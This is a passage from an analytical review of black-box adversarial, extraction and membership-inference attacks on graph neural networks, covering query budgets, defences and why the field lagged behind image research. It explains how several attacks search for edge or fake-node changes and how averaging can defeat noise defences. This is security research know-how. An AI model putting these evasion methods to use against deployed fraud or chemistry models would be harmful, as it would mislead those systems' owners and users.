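*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, a program that uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which edges to add or delete. After a fixed number of changes, it receives a reward of 1 if the model's label is wrong and −1 if it is right, so it needs only hard labels. RL-S2V picks one end of each edge first and then the other. In a graph of 50 nodes, it therefore compares 50 nodes and then 49, instead of 1,225 pairs.

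After training on one set of graphs, RL-S2V could attack new ones without querying the model about them, so an operator watching for repeated queries about the new graphs would have seen none. In a test on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the attack reduced a model's accuracy from 98.7% to 58.0%, while random changes reduced it to 86.0%.

The same paper tested a genetic algorithm, which needs the model's probabilities. It keeps 100 altered versions of a graph, selects those with the highest loss, mixes their edges and makes a few random changes. Ten rounds take about 1,000 queries. On Cora, where the attacker could delete one edge near the target node, both methods reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%, so hiding the probabilities made no difference there.

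Trying every permitted deletion reduced accuracy to 70.7%, so neither method could have lowered it much further. This exhaustive search wouldn't have taken many queries. If every node has four neighbours, and few of those neighbours are connected to each other, there are about 16 edges within two steps of the target, and an attacker could test them one by one.

### Searching with hard labels

Mu and colleagues also use only hard labels, but they calculate which edges to change instead of using trial and error. They give every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, and they add or remove the edge between the pair if the number reaches 0.5. They can adjust these numbers in small steps, even though an edge must be either present or absent.

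The attacker starts with a promising set of numbers and scales them all up or down to find the point where the label changes. They then adjust the numbers' relative sizes slightly and need only one more query to check whether the adjustment helped. With this shortcut, the attack needed 13.9% as many queries as it did without it on IMDB, a dataset of film collaborations.

A shorter distance to the point where the label changes doesn't always mean fewer changed edges. For two pairs of nodes, the numbers (0.61, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.5) are almost equally far from zero, but the first changes one edge and the second changes two. The search therefore considers both distance and direction.

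On NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds, the attack succeeded on about 92% of test graphs, compared with 75% for RL-S2V under the same limit on changes. The attack changed 4.33 edges on average.

### Predicting which query to send next

Wan and colleagues' attack, GRABNEL, uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function using few evaluations. The attacker trains a simple statistical model on the responses so far to predict the attack loss of altered graphs they haven't submitted yet. Unlike the surrogate in model extraction, this model only has to predict how variations on one graph will score. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so the attacker can choose between a change with a high predicted loss and one whose result would improve later predictions.

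GRABNEL changes one edge at a time. If it can't find a single change that works, it keeps the best one and looks for a second, and it can undo earlier changes. The budget is 40 queries per permitted edge change, up to 20,000 per graph. In the main tests, the attack can make up to 48 edge changes and 1,920 queries on a 40-node graph. The paper calls the attack query-efficient, but 1,920 queries are enough to try every possible single-edge change on such a graph twice.

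Yang and Long (2021), in *Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks*, use existing software for gradient-free optimisation. Their attacker may change only the target node's edges. They represent each candidate attack as a short list of nodes to connect to or disconnect from the target, which makes the search much smaller than considering every combination of edges.

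With about 300 queries per target on Cora, the attack changed the predicted class of 46% of targets when it was allowed to change two edges, and 86% when it was allowed four. The paper's headline figure of more than 95% comes from a different test, in which the owner retrained the model on the altered graph.

### Designing fake nodes

*Cluster Attack* adds four fake nodes without changing the existing edges. It connects each victim to one of them, so it has to choose which victims share a fake node. For each victim, it changes a fake node's features one at a time and keeps every change that lowers the model's score for the correct class relative to the class the attacker wants. It then assigns victims that are vulnerable to similar features to the same fake node.

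The attack uses most of its queries to test features, and Cora has 1,433 of them. With three victims, it takes about 10,000 queries and succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 7% for random fake nodes. With ten victims, it takes about 20,000 queries and succeeds 72% of the time, barely better than an older method's 70%. On the much larger Reddit graph, it uses 21,000 queries on 12 victims and succeeds only 15% of the time.

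The query limits discussed earlier would often stop an attack of this size. But on Cora and Citeseer, the attack still worked well with 40% of the queries.

The most recent of these attacks, TIRBA, from *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), uses one fake node with one edge. It uses reinforcement learning, as RL-S2V does, but gets its reward from the model's scores. As a starting guess, it steers the fake node's features towards the average for the class that the model ranks second most likely for the target.

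This raised the share of Cora papers misclassified by a GCN from 19.8% to 63.8%. The model now misclassified at least 55% of the papers it had previously classified correctly. An attacker can therefore cause many errors by adding one node, whereas the older attack used four.

The main tests involved no choice of edges, because a fake node with one edge has to use it to reach the target. They therefore don't test the joint design of features and edges, which the paper presents as its main advance. We also can't tell whether TIRBA would be affordable against a paid service, because the paper gives no query count, or whether it would be effective on a payment network, because all four datasets are citation graphs.

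### How much the answers contribute

Some models fail after almost any change, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't show that the search was better than random changes. The table therefore gives the target's accuracy before the attack, after random changes, and after the full search.

| Attack and test | Before | Random changes | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Cora, one deleted edge | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.2% |
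| Wan and colleagues, proteins, GCN | 71.7% | 19.5% | 10.8% |
| Wan and colleagues, proteins, Graph U-Net | 79.5% | 75.0% | 58.8% |
| Wan and colleagues, scientific collaborations, GCN | 79.7% | 67.0% | 35.4% |
| TIRBA, Cora, GCN | 80.2% | 76.3% | 36.2% |
| TIRBA, PubMed, GCN | 76.3% | 37.2% | 11.2% |

On the protein graphs, random changes caused most of the GCN's failures. Graph U-Net, a more complex architecture, withstood random changes much better on the same data, so the weakness is partly due to the model. On PubMed, one random fake neighbour was enough to make the GCN misclassify more than half of the papers it had got right.

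The random search that Wan and colleagues tested is a crude exploratory attack, because it queries the model to see which attempts worked. They found that it became much stronger when it changed one edge at a time and kept the best result. In some tests, this version eventually succeeded about as often as the full method, though it needed more queries and more changes.

The TDGIA attack plans its fake nodes without querying the target. In the 2026 tests on GCNs, it raised misclassification to 28.6% on Cora and 70.0% on PubMed, while TIRBA reached 63.8% and 88.8%. The target's answers therefore seem to help a great deal on Cora and less on PubMed, although the two attacks differ in other ways too.

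### Which changes an attacker could make

Researchers usually call a change unnoticeable if it is small. Dai and colleagues limit how many edges the attacker may change and how far apart the two nodes joined by an edge may be. They argue that adding many friends in a short time, or befriending someone with no friends in common, would look suspicious in a friendship network. Zügner and colleagues instead require the altered graph to preserve important characteristics of the original data.

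Limiting how far apart newly connected nodes can be may not protect a model much. When Wan and colleagues allowed GRABNEL to add edges only between nodes within two steps of each other, it succeeded as often as it did without the limit. Its changes tended to cluster together anyway.

A small change can still be impossible for the attacker to make. In Dai and colleagues' test on Cora, the deleted edge could be anywhere within two steps of the target, so in a payment network it might be a payment between two strangers. Even B can't delete a payment that has already gone through. The change in the fourth row of the table for B would be useless to a real fraudster, while the one in the fifth row requires only a new account and a small transfer.

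Mu and colleagues consider edge changes practical because people in a social network can influence who interacts with whom. Wan and colleagues disagree about Twitter and rule out changes to existing accounts and tweets. Their attacker tries to fool a fake news detector by creating new accounts that reply to or retweet existing ones. The new accounts may make up at most 5% of the discussion, and each may have no more connections than an average account.

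GRABNEL made the fake-news detector about a third less effective under these rules. Random search also did reasonably well, because the discussions were small. The new accounts almost never replied to the original tweet and usually attached to an account at the edge of the discussion. *Cluster Attack* likewise found that victims with few neighbours were easier to fool, probably because each neighbour has more influence on them.

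The search may be harder to carry out than the final change. Someone who submits their own graph to a chemistry service can try a thousand versions of a molecule without making any of them. On a live network, the attacker has to make each change before querying the model about it. *Cluster Attack* would involve editing the profiles of fake accounts thousands of times and reading the model's scores after each edit. The attacker can't edit some features, such as an account's age. These searches are therefore much more plausible against services that accept a whole graph from the user.

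Malware detection, one of Mu and colleagues' examples, falls in between. The attacker can build and test many versions of a program in private, but each version has to produce the altered graph and still work. Adding a harmless connection between two parts of a program may be easy, but deleting an existing connection could break the program.

### When the correct answer changes too

An attack succeeds only if the model's new answer is wrong. Dai and colleagues could check this in their first experiment, where the model classified graphs as having one, two or three separate pieces. Adding an edge between two pieces changes the correct answer, so they rejected any such change. They had no similar check for Cora, so they relied on keeping changes small. Allowing two deletions would have reduced accuracy to 60% or lower, but they considered that too large a change for nodes with so few neighbours.

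This problem is much worse for molecules. If we leave out the hydrogen, ethanol is the chain carbon–carbon–oxygen. Moving one bond gives carbon–oxygen–carbon, which is dimethyl ether. Ethanol boils at 78°C and dimethyl ether at about −24°C, so a model that changes its prediction after this edit may be right.

Mu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the predicted label of the altered graph differs from the original label. Their formula doesn't require the altered graph to keep its true label, or to represent a compound that could exist. Some of the successes behind the 92% rate on NCI1 may therefore be correct answers about different compounds, or answers about impossible ones. A chemist would have to assess the altered compounds to find out how many.

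The limit on changes is also looser than the paper's description of it as a share of the graph's edges, because the formula divides by the number of pairs of nodes. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs, so a 10% limit allows 43 changes, which is usually more than the number of bonds. The average of 4.33 changes is far below that, but it would still turn most molecules into different ones.

Adding fake nodes is less likely to change the correct label of the node under attack. A paper on genetics is still about genetics when an irrelevant paper cites it, and a fraudster is still a fraudster after receiving a payment from a new account.

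### Defences

In adversarial training, the owner adds altered graphs with their correct labels to the training data. Dai and colleagues expected this to help, but tested only a substitute that needs less computation, which is to delete random edges during training. On Cora, RL-S2V reduced accuracy by 9.8 percentage points for an ordinary model and 8.9 for one trained with random deletions. Random deletions don't resemble the carefully chosen ones in an attack, so this result is weak evidence about how well full adversarial training works.

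Owners can also clean the graph. GCN-Jaccard removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and GCN-SVD keeps only the broad patterns in the adjacency matrix. In Yang and Long's tests, neither stopped evasion. With six changed edges, the attack succeeded on 86% of targets for an ordinary GCN, 93% for GCN-Jaccard and 90% for GCN-SVD.

But this test wasn't fair to the defences because, as Yang and Long explain, both process the graph before training, so an attacker who changes it afterwards bypasses them. When they retrained the models on the altered graph, so that the defences could clean it, changing four edges succeeded on 85% of targets for the ordinary GCN, 58% for GCN-Jaccard and 49% for GCN-SVD. An owner who cleaned the graph before every answer might get similar protection, but the evasion test didn't cover that.

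Mu and colleagues adapted the second kind of cleaning to whole graphs and found that it made the model more robust but less accurate. They also trained a detector to tell normal graphs from ones their attack had altered. On a dataset of graphs made from images, where the attack could change up to 20% of edges, the detector missed 47.5% of the altered graphs. It was trained on examples of this attack, so it might miss more graphs altered by an unfamiliar one. But an attacker has to submit many altered graphs during the search, so a detector that checks every query has many chances to catch one.

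The goal of certified robustness is to prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, however the attacker searches. In the A–B–C example, we can check all three possible single-edge changes by hand. C's number is 9 without the edge A–B, 12 without B–C, and 6 with a new edge A–C. All three are above 5, so no single edge change can make C look legitimate.

Larger graphs have too many combinations to check. Randomised smoothing avoids checking them all by running the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and returning the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, the owner can show with high statistical confidence that no change up to a certain size would have altered the result. Each answer requires many runs of the model, and the random alterations may make the model less accurate. Wan and colleagues left tests of GRABNEL against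 smoothing to future work, and the 2026 paper tests TIRBA only on undefended models.

A certificate also covers only the kind of change it describes. C is safe from any one change to the edges among A, B and C, but if an attacker connects C to a new account with a feature of −6, C's number falls to about 4.3 and the model labels C legitimate.

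## Why these attacks were studied later and less than those on images and text

In 2021, researchers who attacked GNNs often said that few others had done so. Yun Shen and colleagues wrote that exploratory attacks on GNNs "remain understudied" compared with causative attacks on GNNs and with model extraction from image and text models. In a paper on membership inference, Xinlei He and colleagues wrote that most privacy attacks targeted images and text and that the risks of GNNs were largely unstudied. The two papers aren't independent evidence, since Shen, He and Yang Zhang worked on both.

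Whether attacks on GNNs are studied less than attacks on image models is a separate question from whether exploratory attacks on GNNs are studied less than poisoning. Researchers could study attacks on GNNs as much as attacks on image models but focus mostly on poisoning, or they could give little attention to attacks of any kind on GNNs.

### Exploratory and causative attacks on GNNs

Shen and colleagues cite ten papers when they introduce causative attacks on GNNs. They say only a few studies have looked at exploratory attacks, and cite three, all from 2020: one on link inference, one on membership inference and one on model extraction.

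The gap is smaller if we count every paper that they cite in either category, which gives 13 causative and five exploratory. One of the 13 is about defence, judging by its title. Another introduced RL-S2V, which is exploratory by the test used here because it learns from the target's hard labels. Correcting for both leaves 11 causative attacks and six exploratory ones, so the ratio falls from more than three to one to less than two to one. It might fall further, because some of the 11 may also query the target.

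The number of exploratory attacks was also growing quickly. Researchers published at least five between 2018 and 2020, and at least ten in 2021 alone, including LinkTeller, GRABNEL and Shen and colleagues' own attack. The description "only a few" was therefore soon out of date. Causative attacks probably multiplied too, so these counts don't show that the gap closed.

The preference for causative attacks and evasion extends beyond graphs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of research on model extraction, notes that general surveys of machine learning security usually mention extraction only briefly and concentrate on evasion and poisoning. Graph researchers may simply have shared the wider field's priorities.

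### Graphs compared with images and text

Oliynyk and colleagues also provide the best data for comparing graphs with images and text. They list 41 papers on attacks that train a surrogate model, and the type of data used to test each attack. Three of the papers used two types of data, so we count them once under each type.

Of the 41 papers, 27 (66%) tested their attacks on images, seven on tables of data, five on text, four on graphs and one on other sequences. One of the four graph papers is about link inference, which isn't model extraction as defined here. The list also leaves out several attacks on image generators and on models that return embeddings of images, which the survey describes elsewhere. The gap between images and graphs was therefore a little wider than these counts show.

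Text had only slightly more papers than graphs, five to four, or five to three without link inference. The usual phrase "images and text" obscures how close the counts were. Around 2022, researchers had rarely tested extraction on anything but images.

The evidence for membership inference is rougher. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) reviewed over 100 papers on attacks and defences from before September 2021. At least three membership inference attacks on GNNs had appeared by then, which would be about 3% of the total. Only one of the 17 papers that the review discusses when describing attacks on different kinds of model is about graphs. Hu and colleagues chose these 17 because each was new in some way, so the selection doesn't represent the field as a whole.

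A more recent survey appears to reverse the picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, have separate sections on attacks against text, vision and graph models. We counted the different works cited in each:

| Survey | What we counted | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliynyk and colleagues | Papers that train a surrogate, by test data | 27 | 5 | 4 |
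| Zhao and colleagues | Works cited in the section on each type of data | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Most attacks on images appear in the survey's general sections, so the second row doesn't show that graphs have overtaken images. For example, the survey's section on the data that attackers use names seven attacks, including Knockoff Nets and Copycat, and Oliynyk and colleagues list all seven as tested on images. The survey treats images as the default and gives attacks on graphs their own heading because they are unusual.

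The 12 graph works also cover different topics, including link inference (three works) and making a GNN's decisions less fair (one work). They make up 40% of the 30 works in the three sections, but only about 4% of the survey's full bibliography, which has at least 275 entries. Neither figure measures the share of extraction research that deals with graphs, because the first leaves out most image attacks and the second includes background reading.

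The number of attacks has grown, though. Researchers published at least three extraction attacks on GNNs by the end of 2021 and at least seven more between 2024 and 2026. We can't tell from these surveys whether the share has also grown, because research on other models expanded too.

### A smaller field or a neglected one

There may be fewer papers on attacks against GNNs only because fewer people work on GNNs. To show that these attacks were neglected, we would have to compare the number of attack papers with the amount of research on each kind of model.

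If security researchers had studied image models and GNNs in proportion to the amount of research on each, we would expect the ratio of attacks to match the ratio of research papers. Oliynyk and colleagues list 27 attacks on image models and four on GNNs, a ratio of about seven to one, or nine to one without the link inference paper. By this measure, GNNs were neglected only if research on image models was less than about seven to nine times as large as research on GNNs.

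Neither survey gives the sizes of these fields. Image classification had a long head start, so a ratio of that order seems plausible for 2022, and the gap may reflect only the fields' difference in size. A single extra graph paper would also change the estimate noticeably.

Relative to the size of each field, these attacks were almost certainly studied less on text than on graphs. There were between 1.25 and 1.7 papers on attacking text models for each paper on attacking GNNs, but research on language models was almost certainly more than twice as large as research on GNNs.

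It would also make sense to compare the number of attack studies with the number of deployed GNNs, not just with the number of research papers. If many banks use GNNs to detect fraud, a handful of studies may be too few even if the academic field is small. Nobody seems to have counted deployed GNNs, so we can't make that comparison.

### New models and transductive benchmarks

Shen et al. and He et al. report the gap but hardly explain it. Several explanations are plausible, and each has other implications we can check.

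GNNs may have been too new for these attacks to be studied earlier. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues published the first attack that trained a surrogate on a target's answers, and Kipf and Welling introduced GCN. GraphSAGE and GAT followed in 2017, the year of the first membership inference attack on a neural network classifier. The first extraction attack on a GNN came in 2019 and the first membership inference attack on a graph embedding model in 2020, each three years after its non-graph counterpart.

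The newness of GNNs can explain why nobody tried to copy one in 2016, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of attempts in 2018. If newness caused the delay, extraction attacks on other new models should have been similarly late. BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, appeared in 2018, and Krishna and colleagues published an extraction attack on BERT-based models only about a year later. Other kinds of attacks on GNNs should have been late too, but two that alter graphs to fool GNNs, RL-S2V and one by Zügner and colleagues, already existed in 2018.

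The early benchmarks may also have discouraged such attacks. Researchers usually trained GNNs transductively on citation graphs such as Cora, which left an outsider with little to query. Shen et al. and He et al. both chose inductive targets instead.

The first extraction attacks on GNNs, in 2019 and 2020, targeted transductive node classifiers, as did the first link inference attack. Models that could answer outsiders already existed, though. By 2017, Gilmer and colleagues had trained GNNs that predict the properties of molecules, and such models can process a new molecule. Membership inference against graph classifiers came only in 2021. Transductive benchmarks may have delayed work on membership inference, which makes little sense without an inductive model, but they didn't stop people from attacking GNNs in other ways.

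### Unclear queries and difficult data

Another explanation is that it isn't obvious what counts as one query to a GNN. An image classifier receives one picture and returns one answer, but a GNN's answer about a node can depend on whether the user also submits the node's neighbours. The number of queries can be ambiguous too. An attacker who submits the A–B–C path and gets back a number for each account has sent one request and received three answers. If the service returns only one answer per request, the attacker has to submit the same path three times to learn the same thing.

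As we would then expect, papers measure query budgets in somewhat incompatible ways. For the four graph papers, Oliynyk and colleagues list budgets of 70 queries, 60 to 120 queries, about 5,900 queries and "10% of nodes". This makes attacks hard to compare, but not hard to carry out. He and colleagues' combined attack even exploited the ambiguity by querying each node both ways. A request to a chatbot is just as hard to define, since it can contain one word or a long conversation, yet there have still been many attacks on language models.

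Graphs may also be harder to attack. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that random queries work less well on GNNs because a graph can vary in more ways than other data, in its edges as well as its features. In support of this, a surrogate that Song and colleagues trained on a random graph did no better than always guessing the largest class. But random queries are unreliable for images as well. In one attack that used only noise, the copies' accuracy ranged from 10% to 96%.

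He and colleagues give reasons why GNNs might be easier to attack. GNNs usually have few layers and come in fewer varieties than image models, so an attacker has a better chance of training a similar model. Different graphs also tend to share features, such as a few nodes with very many neighbours and many nodes with few, which makes useful shadow data easier to find. Early results also suggest that graphs were not too difficult to attack. The 2019 extraction attack reached between 64% and 80% fidelity with 70 queries, although its attacker knew part of the training data.

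### Public services and research fashions

Oliynyk and colleagues name Amazon, Microsoft and Google as companies that sell access to machine learning models. Public GNN services are much harder to find. Research on copying image classifiers is therefore easier to justify, because the researcher can point to a product that someone might attack.

If services attract research, research on attacks against text models should have increased after chatbots became popular. The surveys fit this prediction. Oliynyk and colleagues list only five extraction papers that used text. Three years later, Zhao and colleagues cite nine text papers, and at least five of them deal with large language models, including work on stealing the prompts behind commercial applications.

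However, researchers don't need a public service to study these attacks. For most of the image attacks in their list, Oliynyk and colleagues could state or estimate the target's architecture and size, which suggests that researchers usually attacked models they had trained themselves or downloaded. Research on extracting GNNs also grew from 2024 without any obvious boom in public GNN services. Still, the lack of services probably reduced the incentive to study these attacks.

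The success of early research on attacks that alter graphs may have mattered more. Shen and colleagues describe how others followed Zügner and colleagues' 2018 attack with new ways to change a graph and new goals for doing so. A researcher choosing a topic in GNN security would have found datasets, baselines and an active debate about poisoning and evasion, but almost nothing to build on for model extraction.

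If this explanation is right, research on defences should have followed the same path. Shen and colleagues report that it did, and that the existing defences for GNNs protected them only from causative attacks. Exploratory attacks should also have come from people outside that debate, and there is some evidence that they did. Yang Zhang and Michael Backes, who worked on early link inference and membership inference attacks against GNNs, had already helped to develop an attack that needed only one shadow model to infer membership in other models' training data.

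Early interest in altered graphs can explain why exploratory attacks lagged behind other attacks on GNNs, but not why GNNs received less attention than image models. Research on images also began with altered inputs, yet extraction and membership inference still became large fields there. The smaller size of the GNN field and the lack of GNN services are better explanations. These judgements are based on a handful of dates and paper counts. Interviews with the researchers, or a count of all GNN papers by year, would test them much better.

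### Where the evidence is still thin

The lack of services has also left a gap in the evidence. Researchers who publish exploratory attacks on GNNs have usually trained the target themselves, so they know little about the limits, prices and checks that a real attacker would face. Real services can also have weaknesses that don't exist in a benchmark. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that Amazon and Microsoft let customers either choose the training settings themselves or pay more for the platform to find good settings, which it might then keep secret. Wang and Gong showed how to recover such settings, a weakness that nobody could have discovered by querying a GNN trained on Cora.

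Most of the graphs are also small. The four in He and colleagues' study have between 2,708 and 19,793 nodes, while a large bank has millions of customers. The difference matters especially for link inference. In a graph with a million nodes and four neighbours per node, there are two million links among 500 billion pairs, or one in 250,000, compared with one in 680 in Cora. An attack that found every link but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the unlinked pairs would produce 500 million false positives, and only about one flagged pair in 250 would be linked. Results from Cora are therefore weak evidence of whether such an attack would be useful on a graph that large.

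Most extraction attacks on GNNs copy models that classify nodes. Shen and colleagues left attacks on models that classify whole graphs to future work because they would need a different method. This omission is unfortunate because the chemistry services that outsiders are most likely to be able to query make predictions about whole graphs.

The attacks that do exist are also hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues complain that extraction papers report their results in different ways. Of the graph papers they list, one reports only fidelity, two report accuracy and fidelity, and the one on link inference reports an AUC. The papers also used different datasets and numbers of queries, so we can't tell which method is best. GraphIP-Bench, from 2026, is an attempt to provide a common benchmark for GNNs.

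Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting a third measure, transferability, which is the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the target. Their list has no transferability score for any of the four graph papers, although it would be the most direct measure of a copy's value for reconnaissance. Fidelity isn't a good substitute. In an early attack on image classifiers and other models, the copies had fidelity between 61% and 89% but transferability of 96% to 97%, so a copy that often disagrees with the target can still be very useful for fooling it. We don't know whether this is also true of GNNs.

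Finally, few studies let attackers and defenders respond to each other. For example, Shen and colleagues tested random noise as a defence, but their attack made no attempt to remove it. Yan and colleagues, who studied other kinds of model, did adapt their attack to a defence that adds noise to some answers. They sent the same queries repeatedly and compared the results, and their copies of the models reached between 88% and 100% fidelity.

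Graphs would give both attackers and model owners more options. Suppose the owner of the averaging model adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every answer. An attacker who submits the A–B–C path 100 times and averages the answers about A reduces the error to about 0.1. The owner could prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query. The attacker could then join an extra node D to C and change D's feature each time, so every query looks new. D is three steps from A, so the true answer about A is always 4.5, and averaging works again. To stop this, the owner would have to reduce each submitted graph to A's 2-hop subgraph before checking whether the query is a repeat.
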